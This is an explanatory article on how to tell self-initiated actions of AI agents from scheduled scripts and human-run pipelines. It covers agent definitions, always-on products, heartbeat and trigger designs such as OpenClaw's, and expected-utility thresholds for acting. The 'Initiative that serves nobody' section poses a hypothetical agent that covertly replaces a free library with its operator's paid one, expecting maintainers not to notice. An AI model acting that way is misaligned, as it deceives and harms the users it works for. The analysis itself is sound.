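# Self-initiated action by AI agents, and how to tell it from scheduled scripts and human-run pipelines

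## Scripts, human-run pipelines and agents with standing objectives

An AI agent's action is self-initiated if the agent chose it while running, no current request or preset rule had already determined it, and the agent could have left it undone. An assistant that finds an unpaid bill and drafts a reminder nobody asked for is initiating an action, while a program that sends the same reminder on the first of every month is following a preset rule. Someone who sees only the result, such as a message posted at three in the morning, often cannot tell whether a model chose to post it, a script produced it on a timer, or a person typed an instruction and pasted in the answer. If the message does harm, someone has to change the agent's goal or permissions, correct the script, or deal with the person, depending on the source.

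A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces a continuation of it. It runs only when other software sends it input. To let the model act, a developer gives it a list of functions and their descriptions, such as "read this file" or "run the tests". The model's reply can then include a structured request, known as a tool call, to use one of these functions. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

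An agent loop repeats this exchange. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with the result of each step feeding into the next. The loop ends when the task is complete or when the software reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of iterations. A run is all the work from the loop's start to its end.

A scheduler starts programs at set times. The best-known one, cron on Unix systems, reads a table of times and commands and runs each command at its listed time. A task run this way is called a scheduled job or cron job. Cron starts a backup and an agent loop in the same way. Whatever starts a run is its trigger, which can be a clock time, a message, an outside event or a heartbeat. A heartbeat is a periodic wake-up at which the agent looks for work and may do nothing.

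### One maintenance task, done four ways

Most software depends on packages of code that other people wrote. New versions of those packages can close security holes, but they can also break the programs that rely on them. Somebody has to install the new versions and check that everything still works.

A script can update a project's packages every night without anyone starting it. At 2 a.m., cron starts a program that checks a package registry for newer versions, installs them and runs the project's tests. If the tests pass, the program opens a change request, which is a proposed edit that a maintainer can accept or reject. If they fail, it writes a line to a log and stops. This is scripted orchestration, in which code fixes the steps, their order and their conditions in advance.

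A developer can do the same task with a model's help. The developer pastes the list of packages into a chat window, asks which ones need attention, reads the edit the model proposes, perhaps asks for a second version, and posts it. In a human-run pipeline like this one, a person starts, steers or approves each substantive step. The developer may work at two in the morning or post through an account with a robot for its picture, so neither detail shows that an agent acted on its own.

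An agent can also run on a schedule. For example, cron might start an agent loop at two each night with the instruction "keep the dependencies safe and the tests passing". This is a standing objective, a goal that stays in force across many runs and does not specify the actions to take. One night the model may read the published security notices, find one that concerns the project, and update only the affected package. On another it may hold a package back because the release notes warn of a breaking change, replace a package whose author has abandoned it, or do nothing.

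A common hybrid is a fixed workflow with one model step. The script runs as before, but once the tests have passed, it sends the list of changes to a language model and pastes the model's summary into the change request. The wording differs every night and can read as though someone had thought the matter over, but the model cannot choose a package or decline to open the request. How much choice the code leaves to the model is a matter of degree, and the case is less clear if the programmer lets the model answer yes or no to "is this update safe to propose?" The model then picks between two outcomes that the programmer listed, and can leave the request unopened. Anthropic describes a similar pattern called routing, in which a model classifies an input and code sends it down the matching path.

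### Four questions

Four questions separate these arrangements better than a single label does.

| | Who set the goal? | What started the run? | Who chose the action? | Who permitted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly script | The programmer, in code | The clock | The programmer, in advance | The project's owner, by giving the script an account |
| Person prompting a model | The developer | The developer's message | The developer, from the model's proposals | The developer, step by step |
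| Script with one model step | The programmer, in code | The clock | The programmer; the model chooses only the wording | The project's owner, by giving the script an account |
| Nightly agent | The operator, as a standing objective | The clock | The model, during the run | The operator, in advance, within the account's limits |

A nightly script and a nightly agent have the same trigger, so a record of when each ran would not distinguish them.

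Each answer can also change while the others stay the same. If a developer starts the agent by hand with the same instruction, the model still picks the actions. If a security notice, rather than the clock, starts the script, the script has no more choice than before. If the owner requires a signature on every change request the agent drafts, a person controls permission, but the model still chooses what to draft. The company that writes an agent's objective may also be different from the customer who lets the agent into a repository.

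In commercial products, what triggers a run, who chooses the action and who approves it can vary from one instruction to the next. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), which presents an assistant that runs on Google's servers, suggests several instructions for users to try. One has Spark copy the details of every new booking confirmation into a named spreadsheet. An email triggers the run, and the user has already fixed the action. Another has Spark look every Friday at eight for local events the user might like and add up to three of them to the calendar. The clock triggers this run, and the model chooses the events. A third has Spark draft replies to customers and save them for review, so the user decides whether to send them.

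People use "autonomous" in ways that blur these distinctions. Some may call the nightly script autonomous because nobody is present when it runs. Others may use the word for the hand-started agent because it works out its own steps, or only for systems that need no sign-off. "Proactive" is also used loosely. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* that people apply it to simple reminders and recommendations as readily as to systems that anticipate a user's goals and act on them. In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) sort proactive systems by what governs their initiative: a prediction of what the user will need next in anticipatory systems, a commitment to a goal over many steps in autonomous ones, and rules about who should act, when and how strongly in mixed-initiative ones. They argue that all of these presuppose goals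 and standards of success that someone has already specified. The table is consistent with that claim, since a person set the goal in every row.

### Older definitions, tried on a thermostat and a script

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected the definitions of "agent" then in use and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A thermostat meets every condition, which they accept as a risk of defining anything. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally affect what it reads next. It also lacks continuity, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until something calls it again.

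The nightly script resembles the payroll program but comes closer to meeting the definition, because its output affects its later input. Once a maintainer accepts a change request, the next night's run finds the newer version in place. Whether the script has continuity depends on what counts as part of the system. Franklin and Graesser raised a similar question about a definition from IBM, asking whether it would cover a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month", but they left it open. If the script and cron count as one system, that system persists and qualifies, as do the thermostat and Sumpy, a program that compresses and backs up files on a Unix machine and that they class as an agent. If the script counts alone, it fails, but so does the nightly agent, since its loop also stops each night and waits for cron. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish the script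 from the agent on either reading.

The property that would separate them appears elsewhere in the same paper, in a table of traits. Franklin and Graesser call it "flexible", which they define as "actions are not scripted", and treat it as optional. But they require every agent to be goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. That is hard to reconcile with their counting a thermostat as an agent.

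Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, gave initiative a more prominent place. Their "weak notion" of an agent has four properties: autonomy (working without direct human intervention and with some control over its own actions), social ability, reactivity, and pro-activeness, meaning goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative". In one of their opening scenarios, a digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper and, without prompting, starts looking into travel arrangements. A thermostat only reacts, so it isn't pro-active. A script is harder to classify because it acts unprompted and serves a goal, but the definition doesn't specify how to decide whether the initiative is the script's or the programmer's.

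In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) wrote that thermostats and software daemons (background programs, such as one that shows an icon when email arrives) are autonomous but are not agents, because they cannot act flexibly to meet their design objectives. The nightly script is in the same category. This contradicts Franklin and Graesser, who count the thermostat as an agent and treat flexibility as an addition to agency rather than part of it. The 1998 definition is more useful for telling a script from an agent that works toward a standing objective.

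Wooldridge and Jennings also considered a test based on description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Almost anything fits this definition, even a light switch, which one can describe as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. That description is consistent but gains us nothing, because we understand the mechanism. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description needs such language, and add that the need shrinks as people learn more about the system. The test works poorly for an outsider because it depends on this knowledge. The programmer who wrote the nightly script doesn't need to say that it wants safe packages, but a stranger who sees a steady stream of sensible change requests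 may find that description equally useful for the script and the agent.

The distinction developers cite today comes from Anthropic's 2024 guide, which divides systems built on language models into workflows, where predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and agents, where the model directs its own process and use of tools. A thermostat and the plain nightly script contain no language model, so strictly they are neither, although the script does follow a predefined path. Adding the one model step makes the script a workflow under the guide's definition. The boundary between workflows and agents is not sharp, since the guide's workflows include a pattern in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand.

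The nightly agent fits the guide's description of an agent because its model directs the work. But the guide also says that agents begin with a command from a human user or a discussion with one, and the two o'clock run begins with neither. The operator's months-old instruction could count as the command, but that would stretch the word. The distinction works well for its intended purpose of identifying who chose an action, but it was not designed to classify what triggered the run. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a note on the guide, praised it for defining its terms, since most people who say "agent" seem to assume that everybody shares their definition.

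None of these definitions requires an agent to have permission. Franklin and Graesser observed that "agent" ordinarily means either one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission, and they chose to define the first, broader sense. Companies that sell agents to the public have also had to deal with the narrower sense.

### Always-on assistants in late 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, a feature that offers users suggestions drawn from their conversations and connected apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* called it the start of a move from answering questions to being a proactive assistant. Google followed on 19 May 2026 with Gemini Spark, which can take recurring tasks and triggers, according to Gizmodo's *Google Comes for OpenClaw With Gemini Spark, a Personal AI Agent*. Google says that Spark keeps working when the user's laptop is closed,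 that it "always operates under your direction", and that it is designed to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending email.

Meta released Muse in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, it books travel, manages email and performs other tasks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million Muse downloads in two weeks, and lists rivals from Microsoft, SpaceXAI and a start-up named Instinct. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) argues that this generation differs from Siri and Alexa because it approaches the user first.

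OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reported that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and that the user sets goals and boundaries and leaves the dot to work out the next steps. When a dot has no assigned task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research. For this it gets only read-only tools, so it cannot send messages, change content in apps or control the browser. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* recounts an example from OpenAI in which a tester's dot found that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot prepared an invoice, asked for approval and then sent it. By OpenAI's account, the dot chose to prepare the invoice and a person permitted it to be sent, a combination that the word "autonomous" does not describe.

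By the end of the year, OpenAI was offering dots on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and had switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes software maintenance among dots' "ongoing responsibilities". During organised bug hunts, dots sort the reports, run tests and update engineers' tickets. Users approve every purchase. The company also says that dots have become less likely to ask for permission they already have and still check before important actions, but it gives no figures for either claim. Google's announcement gives no such figures either, so these accounts describe what the products are meant to do, but not how often they act on something no user asked for.

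At a company event in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described chat models as the first phase of AI products and agents as the second. He said the next would be "constantly running proactive AI", the one thing he would prepare for over the coming year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*, his reasoning is partly that most people do not know what to ask a model for, and an agent running in the background with access to a company's whole context would spare them the trouble. He sells such systems, which is a reason to be cautious about his forecast. He did acknowledge that customers already complain about cost, and that companies would have to redesign their security protocols and rethink how they allocate computing power.

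## What wakes an agent when nobody has sent a message

Always-on agents are idle most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, uses "always on" to describe only what the user experiences. The agent sleeps, making no calls to a language model, until something wakes it. It then does a stretch of work, saves what it will need later and goes back to sleep.

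Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for a platform that hosts such agents, describes them as existing continuously but running intermittently. An agent hibernates after about two minutes with nothing to do. The platform then removes its program from memory and keeps only its stored data. When a request, an email or an alarm arrives, the platform restarts the program, loads the data and gives the program the event. Cloudflare calculates that if 10,000 agents are each active 1 per cent of the time, about 100 are running at any moment.

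### One cycle, from event to sleep

Suppose the agent that maintains a project's dependencies can also receive security notices, and one arrives. In Anthropic's scheme, this event starts a run inside a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls. The agent loop then works as in any other agent, and the model updates the affected package and runs the tests. Before the run ends, the agent saves a note that the update is waiting for review, and then it sleeps. A later run that starts a new session can use only saved notes like this one to learn what happened.

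Anthropic lists five parts that surround the loop. An event inbox collects whatever might wake the agent, and timers wake it at chosen times. Memory carries information from one run to the next, an outbox delivers the agent's work to the user, and permissions limit what the agent may do. For an agent that repairs broken builds, Anthropic suggests permitting connections only to the code host and the package registry, according to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026).

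The inbox is meant to prevent two problems with the simpler design, in which every event source calls the agent directly. First, events that arrive together can start competing runs. In the dependency project, two notices a second apart might start two runs that overwrite each other's changes to the package list. Second, a crash can lose an event. If the machine restarted just as a notice came in, no run would start, and the maintainers might never learn that they had missed the notice.

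An inbox is a durable list of events, usually a database table. A small program called a handler only adds each event to the list, and a separate worker reads the list and starts the agent. The list keeps each event's status, so an event that arrives during a run can wait to be processed, and one that arrived before a crash is still there afterwards.

Zapier, a company that connects web services, sells a hosted inbox of this kind. A developer's program leases an event, processes it and then acknowledges it. In most queues that work this way, a lease expires if no acknowledgement comes, and the event becomes available again. This keeps events from being lost, but the same event may be delivered more than once. If the program crashes after the agent has opened a change request but before the event is acknowledged, the agent's next run will receive the same event and may open a second request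 unless it first checks for an existing one.

Duplicate requests are common at scale. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes agents that investigate suspicious emails, where one email may reach many recipients and each copy can trigger an investigation. If an investigation is already under way, the new request joins it and waits for the result. If it has finished, the platform reuses the result. The company reports that about 1.04 million duplicate attempts reused finished results between 30 August and 28 October 2026, or roughly 17,000 a day.

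Timers need durable storage too. On Cloudflare's platform, a timer that exists only in a program's memory disappears when the platform removes the program, but a stored schedule survives. Other software, rather than the agent itself, therefore keeps track of the next wake-up time and starts the agent at that time.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat, step by step

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Its documentation includes the rules for its heartbeat and the exact instruction the model receives.

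A heartbeat is due every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with certain kinds of login to Anthropic's models. Ordinary code then determines whether to call the model. It skips the heartbeat outside any active hours the owner has set (9 a.m. to 10 p.m. New York time in one example from the documentation), and delays it while a scheduled job is running or the main session is busy.

The code next checks HEARTBEAT.md, a text file where the owner can keep a short checklist. If the file contains only blank lines or headings, the code skips the heartbeat to save money. If the file is missing, the heartbeat goes ahead and the model decides what to do. An owner who wants a quieter agent can therefore empty the file, but deleting it won't help.

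The file can also list tasks with their own intervals, such as checking the inbox every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. OpenClaw then includes only the tasks that are due, and makes no call if none are.

Once these checks pass, OpenClaw sends the model a stored prompt in the same form as a user message from a person. The default prompt instructs the model to read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists and follow it strictly. It includes the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." If nothing needs attention, the model is to reply HEARTBEAT_OK. Unless the owner has set a different limit, the run must finish within ten minutes, or within the heartbeat interval if that is shorter.

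OpenClaw treats HEARTBEAT_OK at the start or end of a reply as an acknowledgement, and discards the whole reply if the remaining text is 300 characters or fewer. It treats any other reply as an alert, which it doesn't deliver externally unless the owner has chosen a chat channel for alerts.

This rule applies only to the text of the reply, and the model may have used its tools before replying. It could update a package and reply HEARTBEAT_OK with a one-line note about the update, and nothing would appear in the owner's chat. The chat would look the same if the model had found nothing to do or if the code had skipped the heartbeat, although the stored transcript can still contain the exchange.

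OpenClaw's default prompt restrains the model, but the documentation's explanation of that prompt and the sample checklist both encourage it to look for work. The documentation describes the default prompt as "intentionally broad" and attributes two phrases to it, one nudging the agent to consider outstanding tasks and the other to check on its human during the day. Neither phrase appears in the default prompt printed on the same page, so the explanation may date from an earlier version. The sample checklist has the agent scan the inboxes for anything urgent and, in the daytime, make a light check-in if nothing else is pending.

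The prompt forbids reviving tasks from old chats, and the checklist calls for a fresh look. These instructions don't strictly contradict each other, but they can be hard to apply together because a heartbeat runs in the agent's main session by default, so the model also reads the old chats. Suppose a developer remarked last week that somebody ought to replace an abandoned date library, and the checklist now includes looking for anything urgent in the project. The model has to decide whether replacing the library is an inferred old task, which the prompt forbids, or a response to the checklist, which the prompt requires.

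Owners can also let the agent rewrite HEARTBEAT.md, either by asking it to in chat or by adding a prompt instruction to update the checklist when it goes stale. The agent can then use one run to change the instructions it will follow in the next.

Reading the old chats is also expensive. By OpenClaw's estimate, a heartbeat with the full conversation uses about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments providers bill by), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At one heartbeat every half hour, that is 4.8 million tokens a day, compared with at most 240,000 in fresh sessions.

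Cost has also affected who can use such agents. OpenAI first offered its dots only to Pro subscribers, partly because the feature needs a lot of computing power, according to Altman, as reported in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). OpenAI says efficiency improvements allowed it to extend the feature to the Plus plan later. Anthropic attributes the revival of always-on agents partly to cheaper models. It reports that Opus 5.5 cost 78 per cent less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and 40 per cent less on typical workloads.

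### Heartbeat, scheduled job and event

Heartbeats and scheduled jobs both depend on a clock, but they usually give the model different context. According to *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Nous Research's documentation for the Hermes agent, a heartbeat continues the current conversation, while each scheduled job starts in a fresh, isolated session. Nous Research recommends a heartbeat for work that depends on the conversation and a scheduled job for work that is complete in itself.

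| | Heartbeat | Scheduled job in an isolated session | Event trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the run | An interval passes and the agent is free | A set time arrives | Something happens elsewhere, such as a security notice or a failed test |
| What the model usually has to read | The conversation so far and a checklist | The job's instruction and any stored files | The event, with either an open conversation or stored files |
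| Typical instruction | See whether anything needs attention | Carry out this task | Respond to this event |
| If the agent is busy | The wake-up waits, and several missed ones may merge | Depends on the scheduler | With an inbox, the event waits in the list |

If a developer mentions in chat that the payments library must stay as it is until Friday, a heartbeat run that evening will have the remark in its context, but an isolated job at 2 a.m. will have it only if somebody has saved it in a file the job reads. A security notice can trigger a run within moments, whereas a nightly job might leave the project exposed for most of a day.

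Missing a heartbeat matters less than missing an event. If Hermes is busy through several intervals, it runs one heartbeat afterwards instead of a backlog. This loses little, because each heartbeat checks the current state. Events can't be combined this way. Two security notices, for example, may concern different packages, so an inbox has to keep both.

Hermes and OpenClaw have similar safeguards against needless activity. In Hermes, code gives a user's message priority over a waiting heartbeat, regardless of what the model does. The injected prompt also includes an instruction to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. Nous Research calls this instruction a "Don't-invent-work guard", and it works only if the model follows it.

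The categories overlap in practice. OpenClaw can run its heartbeat in a fresh session, which removes the main difference between a heartbeat and an isolated job. A run labelled a heartbeat also may not have been started by the clock, because a finished background task can trigger one early and the owner can trigger one with a command.

### The same triggers in current products

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a cloud feature called routines. According to AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime*, a routine combines a prompt, a code repository and a trigger, which can be a schedule, a notification from the code-hosting site GitHub or a call from another program. When the trigger fires, Anthropic starts a full Claude Code session on its own servers, even if the developer's laptop is closed. In the first two weeks, uses included nightly change requests to upgrade dependencies.

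According to AI Central, a routine differs from a traditional cron job in that it tries another approach after an unexpected error instead of halting. A script can also have a fallback, but only if its programmer anticipated the problem. In a routine, the model works out the alternative during the run.

Routines can differ in how much they leave the model to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model runs on a schedule, looks through recently merged changes, finds documentation that refers to altered functions and proposes corrections. In another, each change merged into one software library starts a run that ports the change to a sister library in a different programming language. The model still has to write the code, but the event and the prompt already determine which change to port.

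Routines run at most once an hour, while Claude Code's local schedulers can check a development server every five minutes, according to the newsletter writer rickhigh in *Claude Code*. An open Claude Code session can also receive events. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into an always-on AI agent* describes "channels" that bring in test results, chat messages and monitoring alerts while the user is away from the terminal.

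OpenAI offers a similar mix. Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT can run once or repeatedly, watch for changes, and respond to events from Gmail, Slack or GitHub, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. A dot can also carry out such checks, but under different rules from its unprompted research. That research is read-only, and the user's custom rules cannot lift its limits. Scheduled results and unprompted updates arrive in the same conversation, so users can't tell from where a message appears whether it was scheduled or unprompted.

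In Slack, the workplace messaging service, what triggers an automation is separate from what decides the steps that follow. An automation can start on a schedule or on an event, and it can run a fixed workflow, a workflow that hands one step to an agent, or a saved prompt that goes straight to an agent. A team member can also start a task without typing a request, by adding a reaction to a customer's message, so a person may still have started a run that was triggered by an event.

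### Agents that set their own timers

An agent can also schedule its own next wake-up. Claude Code's /loop command repeats a task during a session. According to Anthropic, if the user gives no interval, the model chooses a delay between one minute and one hour after each round. It chooses a short delay while a build is finishing and a longer one when nothing is pending, and it prints the delay and the reason for it.

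The model sets other timers with an ordinary tool call. *Claude Code Deep Dive* (the-gigi, 2026) shows a call to the CronCreate tool with three fields: a schedule of every ten minutes, a prompt to check the tests on a particular change request and summarise any failures, and a setting that makes the task repeat. The model can list its timers with a second tool and delete them with a third. To change an interval, it deletes the old timer and creates another.

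The same kind of timer can reflect different amounts of choice by the model. If the developer asked for a check every ten minutes, the model only translated the request into a schedule. If the developer asked the model to keep watch without giving an interval, the model chose only the interval. But if the dependency agent, working from just its standing objective, holds back a risky update and sets a reminder to look again on Friday, setting the reminder is a self-initiated action. On Friday, the clock starts the run just as it would if a person had set the reminder.

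Agents and scripts can also start one another. Claude Code's Monitor tool lets an agent start a background script and passes each line of the script's output to the model, so the agent doesn't have to keep checking for it. An agent with suitable permissions could also install a nightly script that contains no model call. Every later run would be scripted orchestration, even though an agent decided to create the script.

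An observer cannot tell from the trigger whether a script or an agent is running. Activity every ten minutes could come from a script, a scheduled agent, or an agent that set its own timer. Irregular activity could come from a model choosing its own delays, but also from a script that waits longer after each check that finds nothing, or from outside events that arrive unevenly.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents woken by similar timers can still behave differently. The researchers put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and used cron jobs to wake each one about 400 times in a week, or roughly every 25 minutes. All thirteen had the same HEARTBEAT.md. Two of them, which used the same model and differed only in a file describing their personality, averaged 9.30 and 261.47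 words per post or comment.

The difference in length is not itself evidence of initiative, because the terse agent's personality file included an instruction to speak rarely. The wake-up message also included an instruction to engage with the platform, which gave the agents less room to do nothing than OpenClaw's default heartbeat does. The experiment included no scripts, so it cannot show how closely a script might imitate such agents.

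If a reliable record of the trigger shows that a clock started the run and nobody intervened before the action, it rules out a person prompting the model at that moment. It does not show whether the program's actions were all fixed in advance.

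## How an agent decides whether to act, and how well it chooses

After a trigger starts a run, a program may follow steps that someone fixed in advance, or it may choose for itself whether to do anything. The most detailed recent definition of that choice comes from Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of research on systems that offer help unasked. They judge each action against a specification, meaning either the user's current request or an automation rule that somebody set earlier. A specification may fix an action completely, state only a loose objective, or be empty. An action is a "proactive service intervention" if it meets four conditions:

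1. The system introduces something that the specification did not entail, such as an opportunity to help, a moment to act, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to an outside action.
2. The system could have done otherwise, by staying silent, by simply completing the specified task or by taking another feasible action.
3. It chose the action from beliefs about what the user wants, the state of the environment and the likely consequences.
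4. Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a task they share.

Suppose the nightly dependency agent finds an abandoned date library and opens a change request to replace it. This action meets all four conditions. The instruction to keep the dependencies safe didn't require replacing this library, and the agent could have left it alone. The agent acted on the library's release history and a guess that the maintainers would prefer a supported package, and its goal was something they want.

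A preset timer doesn't act on its own initiative. If a user sets a reminder for nine o'clock, it appears without any prompt at that moment, but the user has already fixed its time and content. The program adds nothing new and has no option but to show it. The same is true of the nightly script, even if a model writes the summary. Tang and colleagues state that choosing the wording, search path or implementation details of work already requested is not a proactive intervention.

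That exclusion is harder to apply to a broad objective. Replacing the date library could be a new subgoal or an implementation detail of "keep the dependencies safe", depending on how much the objective entails. If a security notice names one vulnerable package and only one version that fixes it, the objective nearly determines the update. It leaves more choices open for an abandoned library with no known vulnerability, since the agent might write a replacement, pick one of several rivals or wait. The agent has to make more of the decision itself when the objective is looser, so initiative under a standing objective is a matter of degree.

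The second condition also excludes some actions that look like initiative. If a rule requires the agent to report every critical security hole, reporting one is not a proactive intervention, because the agent had no option to stay silent. A clarifying question counts only if no rule requires it and the answer can change what the agent does next. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) leaves clarifying questions out of its study and defines proactivity more broadly, as anticipatory behaviour meant to meet a user's needs without an explicit request. This definition does not require that the agent could have stayed silent, so it is less useful for excluding a scheduled script whose programmer anticipated the need.

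An action can also be random instead of following a fixed rule. If a script updates a randomly chosen package each night, nobody determined beforehand which package it would update. But the script has no beliefs about the package or its maintainers, so it fails the third condition. This condition is the hardest for an outsider to check because it concerns the basis of the choice rather than the action itself.

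### Initiative that serves nobody

The fourth condition suits a definition of service, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know who chose an action. Suppose the company that runs the dependency agent also sells software packages and has told the agent to increase sales. The agent replaces a free library with the company's paid one. No rule named that library, the agent had alternatives, and it judged that the maintainers wouldn't notice. If the maintainers would not endorse the change and the project gains nothing from it, the action fails the fourth condition, even though the model chose it the same way it might choose a helpful one.

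The fourth condition concerns the aim, not the result, so an agent that breaks the build while trying to help still meets it. It excludes only systems whose objective contains no benefit that the user endorses. Those are among the cases where people most need to know whether a model, a programmer or a person at a keyboard made the decision. Tang and colleagues have good reason to include the condition, because they are describing assistants and want to separate help from manipulation. For identifying self-initiated action, it is better to drop it and ask about benefit separately.

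Their definition doesn't require long-term memory, complex planning, continuous sensing or the use of tools. An agent can proactively warn of an immediate hazard without any memory, and a system that searches years of records only after a user asks is still reactive. An elaborate memory is therefore weak evidence that an agent takes the initiative.

### Belief, permission and four kinds of action

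Tang and colleagues also describe the choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions by a system with incomplete information. They use it to analyse agents and do not assume that existing agents solve its equations.

The hidden state, written *s*, includes progress on the task, the user's goals, how much the user needs help, whether the user can be interrupted, and the long-term outcomes that the user would endorse. The agent sees only part of this. Its belief state assigns a probability to each possible state, given the history *h* of what it has observed and done up to time *t*:

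*b*ₜ(*s*) = P(*s*ₜ = *s* | *h*ₜ)

The dependency agent might, for example, estimate a 0.7 probability that the maintainers want the date library replaced. A new comment from one of them would change that estimate.

At each decision point, the agent has four modes. It can stay *silent*, doing nothing visible but still able to observe. It can *ask* the maintainers whether they want a replacement. It can *assist* by giving them something they are free to reject, such as a draft change request. Or it can *act* by changing something outside itself, for example by merging the change into the project. Besides the mode, an action includes its content and the channel the agent uses.

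The model separates permission from belief. A permission ledger records which actions the user has authorised, on which objects, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified consent, change of scope or withdrawal can change the ledger. If the maintainers have accepted ten drafts in a row, the agent may reasonably become more confident that they would welcome an automatic merge, but the ledger stays the same until they grant that permission.

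Before comparing the value of different actions, the agent discards those it must not take. An action stays available only if the ledger permits it and the probability of a severe loss is below a set limit. The ledger always permits silence. In this model an unauthorised merge is never a candidate, however useful it might be, though the agent may still ask for permission. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty for acting without permission, a large enough expected benefit would outweigh it.

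### When acting is better than doing nothing

The agent then has to decide whether any of the remaining actions is worth taking. One rule for this long predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or create an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this and used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or go ahead.

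Horvitz considers four outcomes. The user either has the goal (*G*) or doesn't, and the system either acts (*A*) or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

Acting: *p* × *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*A*, not *G*)

Not acting: *p* × *u*(not *A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(not *A*, not *G*)

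At the threshold the two are equal. The expression becomes simpler with two abbreviations. Let *B* be the gain from acting when the user wants help, *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(not *A*, *G*). Let *C* be the loss from acting when the user doesn't, *u*(not *A*, not *G*) − *u*(*A*, not *G*). Setting the two lines equal and collecting terms gives

*p* × *B* = (1 − *p*) × *C*, and so *p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

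The system should act when *p* is greater than *p*\*. Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, so the units are arbitrary.

Suppose the dependency agent can either open a draft change request for an update or merge the update without review. To use invented numbers, the draft might bring a gain of 10 if the maintainers want the update and a loss of 2 if they don't, because somebody has to read it and close it. The threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17, so the agent should open the draft even if it thinks the maintainers will probably reject it. Merging might bring a gain of 12, because it also saves the review, but a loss of 60 if the update is unwanted and breaks the program. The threshold for merging is 60/72, or about 0.83.

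The threshold for the same action can change over time. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that a failure to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, cite estimates that a developer takes 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security.

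The two thresholds above compare each action only with doing nothing. If the agent can either draft or merge, merging must also be better than drafting. With the same numbers, the draft is worth 12*p* − 2 and the merge 72*p* − 60. These are equal when *p* is 58/60, or about 0.97. The agent should do nothing below 0.17, open a draft between 0.17 and 0.97, and merge above 0.97. Merging requires a higher *p* here than it would if the agent didn't have the less risky, reversible option of drafting.

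Horvitz reached a similar result with a third option, asking the user. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action but less good than a wanted one, so there are two thresholds, one between silence and asking and one between asking and acting. LookOut's users could set these thresholds directly. Tang and colleagues extend the argument to any number of actions. If each action's utility is a straight line in *p*, the best choice changes only where two lines cross. They warn that a fixed threshold on the probability of need may not be best, because the content and risks of the help also matter.

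### The value of waiting

The simple rule treats silence as nothing happening. The model by Tang and colleagues also accounts for the later choices that silence keeps open. It compares the value of the best available intervention with the value of silence, which includes everything the agent could gain by watching a little longer and then acting.

The option to wait can reverse the result. Suppose the agent estimates a 0.5 probability that the maintainers want an update, and the maintainers will announce in the morning whether they do. Opening the draft now is worth 12 × 0.5 − 2 = 4. Waiting is worth 5, because the agent gains 10 half of the time and loses nothing otherwise. The agent should therefore stay silent tonight, even though 0.5 is well above the threshold of 0.17. If the delay leaves a security hole open and reduces the gain from 10 to 7, waiting is worth only 3.5, and the agent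 should act now.

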